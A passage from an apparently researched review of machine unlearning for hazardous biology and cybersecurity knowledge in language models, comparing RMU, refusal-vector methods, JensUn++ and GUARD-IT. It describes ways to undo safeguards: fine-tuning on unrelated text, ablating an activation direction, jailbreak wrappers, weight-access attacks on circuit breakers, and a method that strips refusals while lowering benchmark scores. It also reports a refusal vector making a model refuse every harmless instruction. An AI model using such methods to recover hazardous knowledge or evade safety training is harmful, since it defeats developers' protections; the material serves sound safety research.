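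The treated models also relearned the hazardous knowledge faster than the untreated ones. The remedy makes a stray virus name in an anatomy question less disruptive, but it doesn't teach a model anything about danger. The model still isn't trained to distinguish a nurse's question about viruses from a terrorist's.

### The 122 withheld questions

If RMU and CUT suppressed only words that appeared in training, hazardous knowledge that the forget set didn't cover might remain. Li and colleagues tested something close to this with 122 biology questions that they had withheld from WMDP as too sensitive to publish. They put these questions to Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B before and after unlearning with CUT.

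Both models scored about as well on the withheld questions as on the public ones, before and after unlearning, so accuracy must have fallen by a similar amount on both sets. With only 122 questions, the margin of error on each score is about 8 points, so a moderate difference between the sets could have gone unnoticed. Still, a drop from well above chance to near chance is much larger than that margin.

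This is good evidence that the effect extends beyond the published questions. It is harder to say whether it extends far beyond the training texts. The withheld questions came from the same process as the public ones, and the forget set consists of papers that the question writers used, so some of the withheld questions may be based on those papers too.

Subject matter is a simpler explanation than recognition of hazard for the fall in accuracy on the withheld questions, which were the most sensitive of all. Those questions are about biosecurity, like the public ones, and accuracy on ordinary virology exams fell to chance as well. A model that responded to hazard should be disrupted more by more sensitive questions, but this test could not have detected that. Accuracy on the public questions was already close to chance, which left almost no room for a bigger fall on the withheld ones.

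The result is evidence against the idea that the model reacts to a short list of memorised words. A detector that responds to many terms and ideas connected with infectious disease would explain both this generalisation and the effect of a single virus name. duahaulaplanh's analysis of Gemma-2-2B also supports this explanation, since the features behind the disruption included words related to infectious diseases.

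### Dangerous requests in everyday words

Someone could ask for help with a biological weapon without using any technical terms. A model that recognised danger would still respond to the purpose of the request, but one that reacted only to vocabulary would treat the request as ordinary and might answer it, because RMU leaves much of the knowledge in the weights.

In the only direct test, which was informal, the researchers who asked about bacteria reworded hazardous prompts to avoid the keywords and translated them into less common languages. Neither change made the RMU version of Zephyr-7B much more responsive. This suggests the detector picks up more than a few obvious words. But the researchers give no figures and don't say how many prompts they tried. The reworded prompts may have kept other terms related to infection, and Zephyr-7B may simply be bad at those languages.

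Peleg and colleagues' test on the Challenger disaster suggests instead that the model recognises only vocabulary, since leaving the name out of the question was enough to bring the knowledge back. But a forget set about one event probably gives a model fewer cues than thousands of biology papers, so removing one name could matter much more in this test.

Avoiding technical terms in the question may not be enough to get a useful answer, because the answer itself would need them. In the bacteria example, the first sentences were fine, but the reply collapsed as it went on. A plainly worded request might get a sensible opening that breaks down once the model starts writing about pathogens. This would give a developer some protection against casual misuse, though the user might still get a few correct sentences. It would be weaker protection against a determined attacker, since researchers have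 shown that some changes to the input can keep the disruption from starting.

RMU does not make a model more likely to refuse dangerous requests on unrelated subjects. Someone who asks how to poison a neighbour's dog, for example, may use no vocabulary from the forget set. The model's reply will then depend on whatever refusal training it had before unlearning, and Zephyr-7B had almost none.

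## Can unlearning be made to end in a refusal?

The main argument for letting an unlearned model break down is that an attacker can't use output such as a page of line breaks. The breakdown also doesn't depend on the model refusing. Supplying the start of a helpful answer sometimes gets past an ordinary refusal, but it didn't work on the RMU version of Zephyr-7B.

Garbled answers also affect people with legitimate questions. A nurse who asks about protection from bacteria gets a sentence or two of advice followed by gibberish, and she can't tell whether the service is faulty or the subject is off limits. A security engineer trying to fix a flaw has the same problem. The broken text also reveals which subject the developer removed. Peleg and colleagues call gibberish and harmful made-up answers unacceptable on ethical and legal grounds, because the developer has no control over what the model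 writes in place of the forgotten fact.

A refusal is much easier to understand, and it could tell a vetted professional where to apply for the original model. But the model has to recognize a dangerous request before it can refuse, and a little fine-tuning or removing one direction from its activations can stop it refusing. If refusal is the only protection, this makes the knowledge available again. Several research groups have therefore tried to build a model that can no longer use the knowledge but still replies in readable sentences.

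### A target vector with a meaning

*Beyond Forgetting* asks what happens if RMU's random vector gives way to one that stands for a concept, such as refusal, that the later layers already know how to use. It defines two training losses. The first, representational addition (RAd), pushes forget-set activations along the concept's direction **v**, a vector of length 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RAd}}=\mathbb{E}_{x_f\sim D_F}\Big[\big\lVert h_{\text{updated}}(x_f)-\big(h_{\text{frozen}}(x_f)+c\,\mathbf{v}\big)\big\rVert_2^2\Big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x_r\sim D_R}\Big[\big\lVert h_{\text{updated}}(x_r)-h_{\text{frozen}}(x_r)\big\rVert_2^2\Big]$$

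Here $h$ is the average over a text's tokens of the MLP's output at layer 7. The second loss, representational ablation (RAb), keeps the retain term and changes the target for the forget set to

$$h_{\text{frozen}}(x_f)-c\,\langle h_{\text{frozen}}(x_f),\mathbf{v}\rangle\,\mathbf{v}$$

where the angle brackets measure how far the original activations lie along **v**.

Besides using a different vector, RAd sets its training targets differently from RMU. RMU gives every forget-set text the same target, whereas RAd adds the same vector to whatever the original model computed. Suppose two passages have the activations (3, −1) and (−1.8, 2.6), with **v** = (0.6, 0.8) and $c$ = 10. RMU would train both towards (6, 8). RAd would train them towards (9, 7) and (4.2, 10.6), which are as far apart as the originals. In principle, then, RAd preserves the distinction between a request for a weapon and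 a question about treatment, although it shifts the activations for both by a large amount.

With $c$ = 1, RAb would remove only the component along **v**. The refusal experiment on Llama-3-8B-Instruct used $c$ = 60, which does more than the method's name suggests because it pushes the component hard in the opposite direction. For example, a component of 1 has a target of −59.

The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell harmful AdvBench instructions from harmless ones in Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests, and used its weights as the refusal vector **v**. They then applied unlearning to WMDP's biology and cybersecurity material and tested RAd on harmless instructions and RAb on harmful ones. They repeated each run with a random vector as a control. The table gives percentages for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

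| Training | Harmless instructions refused | Harmful instructions refused | WMDP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 3.8 | 98.1 | 58.7 | 63.8 |
| RAd, random vector | 4.8 | – | 34.0 | 62.7 |
| RAd, refusal vector | 100.0 | – | 31.8 | 62.5 |
| RAb, random vector | – | 98.1 | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| RAb, refusal vector | – | 1.9 | 38.4 | 55.1 |

RAd with the refusal vector made the model refuse every harmless instruction in the test. This shows that unlearning can control how a model replies, but nobody would want to use the resulting model. It scored only 1.3 points below the original on MMLU, so a developer who checked only multiple-choice scores would have missed the problem.

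The refusals have spread far beyond biology and cybersecurity. Other experiments in the paper show the same spread. When the researchers used a vector for Vietnamese, Vietnamese appeared in 62% of Zephyr-7B's continuations of ordinary English sentences, up from none. The retain set is a likely cause. It consists of Wikipedia articles, so nothing in the training keeps the activations on a user's instruction from changing. The random vector may well spread in the same way, but a count of refusals would not reveal it because the vector has no meaning.

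RAb is the more worrying result. It cut refusals of harmful instructions from 98.1% to 1.9% while lowering WMDP accuracy by 20 points. A developer could cite the lower WMDP score to present this model as a safer version of Llama, even though it would help with nearly any harmful request in AdvBench. *Beyond Forgetting* acknowledges that someone could use the method to suppress safety behaviour.

The effects were weaker on Zephyr-7B. RAd raised refusals of harmless instructions from 8.6% to 37.5%, and RAb lowered refusals of harmful ones from 90.3% to 49.0%. The 90.3% is surprising for a model with so little safety training. Much of it is probably due to the system message placed before each request, which told the model to be safe and avoid harmful content. The scoring may also have raised the figure, since it counted any reply containing a stock phrase, such as "I do not", as a refusal.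 This method doesn't distinguish a well-written refusal from an apology followed by nonsense.

The RAd test used only harmless everyday instructions, so it doesn't show whether a RAd model declines a request about a pathogen. The RAb test used AdvBench, which includes some requests about hacking, but the results aren't broken down by subject. There is indirect evidence from a separate comparison, in which a larger language model judged which of two replies was more grammatical, regardless of whether they were true. On WMDP questions, replies from models trained with a concept vector often beat those from models trained with a random one, so a meaningful vector seems to reduce the breakdown in the text where it is supposed to act. On MMLU questions, the concept vectors made the text worse.

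The knowledge that RAd hides is also easy to recover. When the researchers removed the direction separating the unlearned Zephyr-7B's activations from the original's, biology accuracy in the version with the refusal vector rose from 26.2% to 62.5%. The original scored 63.9%, so the removal recovered 96% of the gap, compared with about 71% in the earlier experiment on RMU. This would be expected, since RAd's loss adds an offset and requires no other change. The random-vector version recovered just as much, so the choice of a refusal vector isn't the cause.

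Two related methods use targets of this kind. Gu and colleagues' ReVa keeps RMU's loss but replaces the random vector with a refusal vector, to make the model more honest about what it can't answer. Shen and colleagues' LUNAR (2025) uses reference prompts, such as questions about people who don't exist, to find the model's internal state when it has no answer, then redirects forget-set activations towards that state. Later layers already process this state when the model gets such questions, so the hope is that they will produce the same sort of coherent reply.

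Training a model to say it doesn't know is an attractive way to handle a nurse's question, since the reply would be readable and true. It is less suitable for a request for a weapon, because an attacker who is told "I'm not familiar with that" may rephrase the request.

### Training on the words of the reply

A more direct approach is to write the desired reply and train the model to produce it. For each forget-set question $x$, the unlearning version of DPO sets a refusal $y_{\text{no}}$, such as "I don't know", against the answer $y_{\text{ans}}$ that the model should lose:

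$$\mathcal{L}_f=\mathbb{E}\bigg[-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\bigg(\beta\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{no}}\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{ans}}\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{orig}}(y_{\text{no}}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{orig}}(y_{\text{ans}}\mid x)}\Big]\bigg)\bigg]$$

The first ratio compares the two replies in the model under training, and the second compares them in the original model. The loss falls as the refusal becomes more probable relative to the answer, which can happen because the refusal's probability rises or because the answer's probability falls. A low loss therefore doesn't guarantee a clean refusal when the model generates its own reply.

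The answer-preserving part of IDK-AP keeps the ordinary answer more probable than "I don't know" on retain-set questions. Without something like this, a model can learn to answer every question with "I don't know". But refusals use similar words, so training against "I don't know" on ordinary questions could easily weaken refusals too. This may be how the Llama-3-8B-Instruct version lost its refusals.

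JensUn, the method whose "No idea" turned into the band No Doubt, measures the gap between the model's output and the desired reply with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ with average $M$, it is

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(P\,\Vert\,M)+\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(Q\,\Vert\,M)$$

where KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Unlike the usual training loss, this one has a ceiling of about 0.69. If the model gives the first word of the refusal a probability of 0.001, the usual loss is 6.9 and the divergence is 0.689. At a probability of 0.5, the two are 0.69 and 0.22. The ceiling helps to stop the forget set from overwhelming the retain set early in training, when the model is still far from refusing.

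Peleg and colleagues designed JensUn++ to eliminate the gibberish. They changed the loss on the refusal text, adjusted the balance between forgetting and retaining during training, paired forget-set questions with retain-set questions, and mixed in prefixes that encourage a refusal. When asked about the singer from their earlier example, a model trained with the new method answered, "Unfortunately, I am unable to verify this information." Several other methods produced gibberish or made-up allegations.

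They tested it on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with their 25 Challenger facts and a large set of questions that the model should still answer. They again counted a fact as remembered if any phrasing revealed it. The table gives percentages. The two training sets differ mainly in how carefully they define where the forgotten subject ends. The newer one, SUITE, includes harmless questions ranging in steps from closely to distantly related to the disaster.

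| Method | Facts remembered, older training set | Other questions correct, older set | Facts remembered, SUITE | Other questions correct, SUITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100.0 | 51.1 | 100.0 | 51.1 |
| RMU | 100.0 | 46.9 | 100.0 | 49.8 |
| JensUn | 12.0 | 45.7 | 0.0 | 49.1 |
| JensUn++ | 4.0 | 47.1 | 0.0 | 50.5 |

JensUn++ did best in both settings, so in this test readable refusals didn't weaken the forgetting or damage other knowledge. This is good evidence that unlearning can end in a refusal for a small, well-defined body of facts, but hazardous biology is a large and poorly defined subject.

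The results from the older training set also include a problem that doesn't show in the averages. Some test questions are about the shuttle but not the disaster, such as the year of its first flight. The original model answered 44% of these correctly, but after training on the older set, JensUn++ answered none. It could still say which letter in "Challenger" is the first to appear twice, whereas the RMU version just repeated "Answer". So JensUn++ had learned to ignore the word on its own, but not that some facts about the shuttle were harmless.

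### Detecting the subject outside the model

Both approaches above change the model's weights. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) presents GUARD-IT, a method that needs no training and intervenes only while the model is running, leaving the weights unchanged.

Before deployment, a small separate encoder turns each forget-set document into a list of numbers and sorts the documents into clusters by subject. The developer runs the documents in each cluster through the language model and stores the average activations at a layer about a quarter of the way up. When a user sends a prompt $x$, the encoder processes it too. GUARD-IT acts only if the prompt is close enough to the centre $\mathbf{c}_j$ of at least one cluster:

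$$\cos\big(\mathbf{c}_j,\phi(x)\big)\ge 0.55$$

where φ(x) is the encoder's output. This is the gate. If no cluster passes, the original model answers as if nothing had been added.

If the gate fires, the system averages the stored activations of the matching clusters and removes whatever they share with the average for retain-set text. It rescales the result to the typical length of an activation, which gives a vector $\hat{\mathbf{v}}$, and changes the activations $\mathbf{h}$ to

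$$\mathbf{h}'=\big(\mathbf{h}-\alpha\hat{\mathbf{v}}\big)\cdot\frac{\lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert}{\lVert\mathbf{h}-\alpha\hat{\mathbf{v}}\rVert}$$

The fraction restores the original length, so GUARD-IT changes only the direction, whereas RMU works by making activations unusually long. For example, with $\mathbf{h}$ = (3, 4), $\hat{\mathbf{v}}$ = (5, 0) and α = 0.2, the subtraction gives (2, 4) and the rescaling gives about (2.24, 4.47), whose length is again 5.

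The replies stay fluent as a result. Turani and colleagues print replies from Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to TOFU's questions about invented authors. One author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. The 3B model listed the father as a chef and the mother as a florist. The 1B model generated only a statement that the parents' jobs had shaped his view of the world. The 8B model gave the right answer, so the redirection had failed on that question. None of the three replies was a refusal, and a user couldn't tell from the style which one was correct.

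On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, GUARD-IT lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 43.1% to 26.5%, while MMLU fell only from 58.9% to 58.1%. Both results are slightly better than RMU's 28.2% and 57.5%. But MMLU averages 57 subjects, so accuracy in computer security could still have dropped sharply, as it did with RMU. If the replies on hacking resemble those on invented authors, the security engineer would get confident but false advice. The same advice would waste an attacker's time, but the engineer would be safer with a reply that contained only line breaks.

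The gate could trigger a refusal instead, and Turani and colleagues tested this as a control on all three Llama models. They kept the gate but replaced the change in activations with a system message telling the model to refuse. Their forgetting score depends on how much probability the model still gives to the true answers, and a higher score means better forgetting. When the forget set was 1% of TOFU, GUARD-IT scored 0.68 on the smallest model, while the refusal control scored 0.13 and the untouched model 0.07. On the two larger models, the refusal control scored 0.11 and 0.15, against 0.66 and 0.54 for GUARD-IT. They conclude that an instruction to refuse only guards the knowledge, while GUARD-IT comes close to the behaviour of a model never trained on it.

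That conclusion depends on what the developer wants. A user of a hosted service may see only the text of a reply, and a polite refusal protects against that user whatever the underlying probabilities. It protects less well against a jailbreak that gets the model to disregard its instructions. On the smallest model, which has 1 billion parameters, the control's word overlap with the true answers was also oddly high, at 0.80 against 0.86 to 0.90 for the untouched model. If the score comes from the model's own replies, as it usually does, the model must often have answered the question despite the instruction to refuse.

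GUARD-IT's protection depends on its gate. On the same small model, with 5% of TOFU as the forget set, the gate fired on 86% of the forgotten questions and 1% of unrelated ones. The other 14% of forgotten questions went straight to the original model. Wrapping the questions in seven kinds of jailbreak modestly reduced the 86% to 74%, but these jailbreaks kept the original question word for word.

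GUARD-IT can also reveal which answers were forgotten. It makes them less probable than text the model has never seen, and Turani and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows this can use it to identify them. Given one forgotten and one unseen example, such an attacker would pick out the forgotten one about 75% of the time. The attack requires access to the model's probabilities, which a company can withhold. But anyone who downloads the weights can leave out the gate and run the original model.

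### Unlearning harmful replies

In 2024 two lines of work used harmful replies as the forget set, instead of texts about a hazardous subject. Zhang and colleagues' method, Safe Unlearning, makes harmful replies less likely and refusals more likely, while preserving ordinary answers to harmless requests. They reported that this kind of unlearning could reduce the success rate of attacks using requests not seen in training from over 70% to under 10%, after training on only 100 examples.

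That is unusually good generalisation, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that harmful replies have a lot in common whatever their subject. Instructions for theft and for making a bomb share a format and even some steps. A model might therefore learn to avoid a type of reply, which would be closer to recognising harm than learning to avoid virology.

The other method is circuit breaking, the extension of RMU. On harmful text, its loss is

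$$\mathcal{L}_f=\max\big(0,\;\cos(h_{\text{frozen}},h_{\text{updated}})\big)$$

which reaches zero once the new activations are at right angles to the old ones. The developer doesn't have to choose a target vector. For a chat model that already refuses, the retain set can include examples of refusals, so the training protects them. Such a model has two defences. It refuses a dangerous request in ordinary English, and if a jailbreak gets past the refusal, its output breaks down as it starts to write something harmful.

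This combination answers much of the objection to garbled output, because an ordinary user would rarely see it. But it has proved less robust than it first looked. Later in 2024, Schwinn and Geisler reported that, with a few changes, an existing attack succeeded against circuit-broken models every time. The attack adjusts the numbers that represent the input words, so it works only for someone who has the weights. Neither method aims to remove the underlying knowledge of biology, so a low rate of harmful replies doesn't show that the knowledge is gone.

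### The designs compared

The figures below are percentages from different models and tests, so only the change within each row is informative. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Design and model | What changes | Reply on the forgotten subject | WMDP | General accuracy | Effect on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAd with refusal vector, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Weights in three layers | Untested; replies elsewhere are refusals | 58.7 → 31.8 | MMLU 63.8 → 62.5 | Refusals 3.8 → 100.0 |
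| RAd with refusal vector, Zephyr-7B | Weights in three layers | Untested | 54.4 → 26.7 | MMLU 58.4 → 51.7 | Refusals 8.6 → 37.5 |
| IDK-AP, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Weights | "I don't know" is the aim | 73.2 → 35.2 (biology) | MMLU 47.3 afterwards | – |
| JensUn++, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Weights | Refusal (facts about an accident) | – | Other questions 51.1 → 50.5 | Depends on the training set |
| GUARD-IT, Zephyr-7B | Activations, at run time | Fluent and often wrong (on invented authors) | 43.1 → 26.5 (cybersecurity) | MMLU 58.9 → 58.1 | Gate fires on 1% of unrelated questions (Llama-3.2-1B) |
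| RMU on harmful replies, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Weights | Rated safe, but may be a refusal or broken text | – | – | Refusals 4.0 → 11.6 on requests that sound dangerous |

No row in the table combines a readable refusal on hazardous subjects, a low WMDP score and normal behaviour on harmless prompts. JensUn++ looks closest, but its results are for facts about an accident. The obvious next experiment is to train it on WMDP's subjects and read the replies.

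### Declining a subject or declining a danger

Even if one of these methods produced a model that declined every request for help with a pathogen, it would be unclear whether the model had recognized the requests as dangerous. DPO and JensUn++ train the same kind of reply to everything in the forget set, harmless or not, so a model can reach a low loss by giving a fixed response to the subject. Models trained with both methods have behaved this way. A version of Zephyr-7B trained with DPO dropped to chance accuracy on unrelated questions when one wrong option named a virus, and a model trained with JensUn++ to forget the shuttle's last flight also forgot its first.

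With GUARD-IT, any recognition happens in the gate, which does not use the language model's activations, so a refusal triggered by the gate would not be evidence of what the model itself had recognised. Turani and colleagues replaced the gate's encoder with a search formula that only matches words, and it worked just as well on their smallest Llama model. They conclude that the gate responds to broad topics. It would treat a question about vaccines and a request for a deadlier virus in much the same way if both used the vocabulary of the forget set.

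RAd's refusal vector comes from the contrast between harmful and harmless instructions, so it may represent harmfulness as much as refusal. RAd then trains the model to add this vector when processing any biology paper in the forget set, including papers on treatment. If so, a researcher who looked inside the model for a sign of danger would find a very strong one that the training had put there.

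The vaccine question would show the sign too. Suppose that in the original model a request for a weapon measured 2 along the harmfulness direction and a question about vaccines measured −1. With $c$ = 24, the value used for Llama, they would measure 26 and 23 after perfect training. Both would look extremely dangerous by the original model's standards, so in a model trained with a refusal vector, the strength of the signal alone is very weak evidence of harm recognition. Better evidence would be the difference between the two measurements, which is still 3.

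Training on harmful replies more plausibly teaches a model something about danger, because the forget and retain sets differ in harmfulness and can overlap in subject. But after this training, Llama refused more harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, which suggests that it relied partly on wording, though Mistral showed no such increase.

None of these losses trains a model both to decline a request for a weapon and to admit ignorance about a vaccine. A model could learn to do both from pairs of dangerous and harmless requests on the same subject. SUITE's graded questions provide part of this training by showing the model where the forgotten subject ends. The equivalent for biology would be a retain set full of ordinary virology, but that may make unlearning less effective, because Li and colleagues found that RMU worked better when the retain set was far from the forgotten subject.

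## What does knowledge recovered by fine-tuning show about recognition?

Further fine-tuning can bring back knowledge that unlearning appeared to remove. Li and colleagues showed this in 2024 by training an unlearned model on the forget set, but their result was ambiguous because the model could have relearned the hazardous papers. Later researchers recovered much of the knowledge using texts that did not contain the answers, so that knowledge must have stayed in the weights. Its presence there doesn't imply that an unlearned model understands a dangerous request and only fails to show it.

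### Relearning from unrelated texts

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, researchers fine-tuned three altered versions of Zephyr-7B: the RMU model, an NPO model and the copy trained only to refuse. They used ten texts from a retain set that did not overlap with the forget set. The texts were probably general biology, since the study tested Wikipedia articles separately. The more recent course project on Llama-3-8B-Instruct used school maths problems, which are even less related to virology.

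The share of the gap recovered makes it possible to compare models with different starting scores:

$$\text{share}=\frac{\text{accuracy after relearning}-\text{accuracy after unlearning}}{\text{original accuracy}-\text{accuracy after unlearning}}$$

For the RMU version of Zephyr-7B, this is (61.6 − 29.9) ÷ (64.4 − 29.9), or 92%. The table gives WMDP biology accuracy in per cent.

| Model and method | Fine-tuned on | Original | After unlearning | After fine-tuning | Share of the gap recovered |
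|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | Ten retain-set texts | 64.4 | 29.9 | 61.6 | 92 |
| Zephyr-7B, NPO | Ten retain-set texts | 64.4 | 29.5 | 52.7 | 66 |
| Zephyr-7B, trained to refuse | Ten retain-set texts | 64.4 | 27.9 | 57.0 | 80 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, RMU | School maths | 73.2 | 28.1 | 69.5 | 92 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ILU-RMU | School maths | 73.2 | 34.0 | 57.8 | 61 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gradient difference | School maths | 73.2 | 26.4 | 54.1 | 59 |
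| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, NPO | School maths | 73.2 | 26.8 | 49.3 | 48 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, NPO-ILU | School maths | 73.2 | 27.2 | 44.3 | 37 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, IDK-AP | School maths | 73.2 | 35.2 | 40.4 | 14 |

Fine-tuning closed 92% of the gap in both RMU models, although they came from different original models and were fine-tuned on different material. In the Zephyr study, five texts from the forget set raised the RMU version to 62.4%, only slightly more than ten unrelated texts did. So the hazardous content of the texts made little difference. With 1,000 retain-set texts, all three Zephyr versions recovered completely.

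Fine-tuning may undo RMU because ordinary biology texts also trigger its disruption. The model would then predict those texts very badly, and training could correct this most easily by weakening the connection between the topic and the target vector. That would explain why a few biology texts are enough to recover the knowledge, but not why training on maths problems also recovers it. RMU may depend on precise weight values that almost any further training disrupts, though neither study tested this.

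The gradient-difference result is weaker evidence about biology, because the maths training seems to have repaired a model that was broken on every subject. The model's MMLU accuracy rose from 24.9% to 54.7% during that training.

The IDK-AP model barely recovered, perhaps because its training removed more of the knowledge. But school maths may also be the wrong material for undoing this kind of training. Gu and colleagues describe a version of the method in which they turned WMDP's biomedical texts into about 10,000 questions on biological weapons and paired them with ten stock refusals. If the course project's model was trained similarly, nothing in a maths problem would conflict with what it had learned. Fine-tuning on ten retain-set texts did restore most of the accuracy of the Zephyr copy trained to refuse. The maths training also lowered the IDK-AP model's MMLU score from 47.3% to 41.1%,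 and this general damage could have hidden some recovery in biology.

### Reminding a model or teaching it

When a model is fine-tuned on texts about the subject it unlearned, it is hard to tell whether the training recovered a fact or taught it anew. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to distinguish the two. They collected facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of major twentieth-century events. They made a model unlearn all of them, retrained it on some and tested it on the rest. If accuracy rises on the facts left out of the retraining, the model must have retained them after unlearning.

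Their definition of removal is stricter than a low test score. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, θ the weights before unlearning and $U$ the unlearning process. The process has removed the answer if

$$I\big(U(\theta);Y\big)=0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, and the original model had learned that date, proper unlearning should leave weights that give no clue as to which of the two dates it had been.

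Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B. They divided the questions into five groups of 157, retrained the model on four and tested it on the fifth. They compared three unlearning methods (RMU, gradient difference and training on wrong answers) on questions about events, MMLU subjects and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed. In every case where unlearning had left other abilities largely intact, the "recovery rate" was at least 88%.

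That figure is the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining, not the share of the gap recovered. The result is strong, but further from full recovery than it sounds. Suppose the original model scores 60% after retraining, and the unlearned model rises from 25% to 52.8%. The recovery rate is 88%, but the share of the gap recovered is 79%. If the unlearned model had stayed at 25%, its recovery rate would still have been 42%.

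Deeb and Roger also checked that the test works. They invented people with random birth years and trained an ordinary model on some of them. Its accuracy on the others never rose above 31.2%, close to chance, so learning some of the birth years did not reveal the rest. They then built a model that was certain to contain hidden knowledge, by teaching it the birth years through changes to only the first half of its layers and then making it unlearn some of them through changes to only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birth years fell to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%.

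Without this deliberate hiding, birthdays were harder to recover. The recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, but high for RMU. Facts that a model picks up in a short fine-tuning run may be easier to remove than facts from its original training. Tests on invented people may therefore overestimate how well unlearning would work on virology.

A failed recovery doesn't prove that the facts are gone. Deeb and Roger note that a method could hide each fact in a different part of the model, so retraining on some facts might not reveal the others. This is another reason to interpret the 14% for IDK-AP cautiously.

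There is also direct evidence that unrelated text doesn't teach hazardous biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents about dual-use biology from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. When they fine-tuned these models on Wikipedia articles, the models' scores on hazardous biology did not improve. Models that had seen the biology in training and were protected by circuit breaking quickly lost that protection under the same fine-tuning.

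### How much of the recovered score is knowledge?

WMDP's biology questions contain clues that help a model guess. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option gives 46% accuracy. Three larger models could all answer 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly from the options alone. A model can therefore score far above the 25% expected from random guessing without knowing the biology.

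Two filtered models, which were trained on very little material about the subject, scored 39.9% and 41.2% on this test, compared with 52.8% for an unfiltered model. Their scores show roughly how a model performs without the knowledge. The RMU models in the relearning studies scored even lower, at 28% to 30%, presumably because RMU disrupts their ability to use the clues as well as their memory for facts. Fine-tuning could then raise the score from about 30% to about 40% by restoring ordinary test-taking ability, without restoring any facts.

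If 40% is the starting point for a model with no relevant knowledge, the share recovered is still 89% for both RMU models. For NPO it falls to 52% in Zephyr-7B and 28% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and for IDK-AP it is only 1%. This correction is rough because a more capable model may also use the clues better, so the right starting point for Llama could be higher than 40%. The clues might explain all of IDK-AP's improvement, but RMU's recovery is much too large for them to explain.

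O'Brien and colleagues found another sign of this problem when they attacked their filtered models by adding optimised disturbances to the activations. The attack raised multiple-choice scores surprisingly far, but it had no similar success when the models had to rate each answer separately, without seeing the alternatives. They suspect that it helped the models use general tricks for multiple-choice questions. A model can therefore appear to recover knowledge even when it has little or none to recover.

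The course project checked written replies from both the RMU and ILU-RMU versions. It did this after removing the direction that separates each unlearned model's activations from the original's, not after fine-tuning. The table gives percentages of a small sample of replies. The newly correct answers were wrong before the direction was removed, and the others were right both before and after.

| Answers | Reasoning supports the right answer | Right option, but the text doesn't support it | Contradictory or incoherent |
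|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, newly correct | 40 | 23 | 37 |
| RMU, correct throughout | 63 | 0 | 37 |
| ILU-RMU, newly correct | 47 | 10 | 43 |
| ILU-RMU, correct throughout | 60 | 10 | 30 |

Fewer than half of the newly correct answers came with reasoning that supported them. Many answers that had been right all along were also incoherent, so much of the incoherence was already there. In the original Llama model, only about 7% of replies were contradictory. The percentages are consistent with samples of about 30 replies, which would give the 40% figure a margin of error of about 18 points, so the difference between newly correct and older answers is uncertain.

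Some of the unsupported answers must be lucky guesses. The RMU model scored 53.9% after the direction was removed. If it knew 39% of the answers and guessed the rest at random, more than a quarter of its right answers would be lucky guesses. The proportion would be higher among the newly correct answers, because that group would exclude most of the questions the model had previously got right by luck.

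The researcher also read a smaller sample of replies written after the maths training and found a similar pattern, but knew which model had written each one. Accuracy on WMDP therefore overstates how much usable knowledge fine-tuning restores. Even so, RMU can't have erased the facts that the model explains correctly after fine-tuning.

### From stored facts to a recognised danger

The argument from relearning to recognition has four steps:

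1. The training texts did not contain the answers, so the facts were already in the weights.
2. A model needs internal features for viruses to answer questions about them, so those features probably survived too.
3. The features were active when a request arrived, so the model detected the topic.
4. The model recognised that the request was dangerous.

There is very good evidence that a model still stores hazardous facts after RMU, and the natural explanation for how it can use them again is that its features for the topic survived. The evidence that the model detects the topic while it is running is that it breaks down selectively on that topic. Relearning alone would not show this, because a feature can exist in the weights and stay inactive until fine-tuning changes something else.

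Recovering knowledge through fine-tuning doesn't show that the model recognised a request as harmful. If fine-tuning on maths brought back the answer "green" to the earlier question about the colour of the lamp in the lighthouse on the imaginary island of Orlen, that would show that the model still had the colour stored when it wrote "lamp the lamp", but not that it had thought the question dangerous. Recovering a fact about a virus is the same kind of evidence, even though the fact is more sensitive.

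Relearning also changes the model under study. Even if a fine-tuned RMU model showed a clear internal signal of harm in response to a request for a weapon, that signal could have been absent before fine-tuning because the later layers, which RMU leaves unchanged, were receiving distorted activations.

A model can recognise an openly dangerous request without expert knowledge, but recognising some less obvious dangers requires it. For example, a model without knowledge of virology may miss the danger in a request that mentions only an obscure laboratory technique, because the danger is clear only from what the technique is for. If unlearning makes that knowledge unavailable, the model could miss the danger until fine-tuning restores the knowledge.

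### Three hypotheses

Unlearning might have hidden the knowledge, erased it, or erased both the knowledge and the ability to detect the topic. The table shows the results expected in each case.

| Hypothesis | Fine-tuning on unrelated text | Probes | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge masked, topic detection intact | Accuracy returns quickly | They can detect the topic, and can read the answers once the masking is removed | Can change abruptly when the subject comes up |
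| Knowledge erased, topic detection intact | Accuracy rises only as far as guessing from clues allows | They can detect the topic but never read the answers | Can also change abruptly when the subject comes up |
| Both erased | Accuracy rises only as far as guessing from clues allows | They can't distinguish the topic from any other unfamiliar subject | Contain the same kinds of mistakes as on other unfamiliar subjects |

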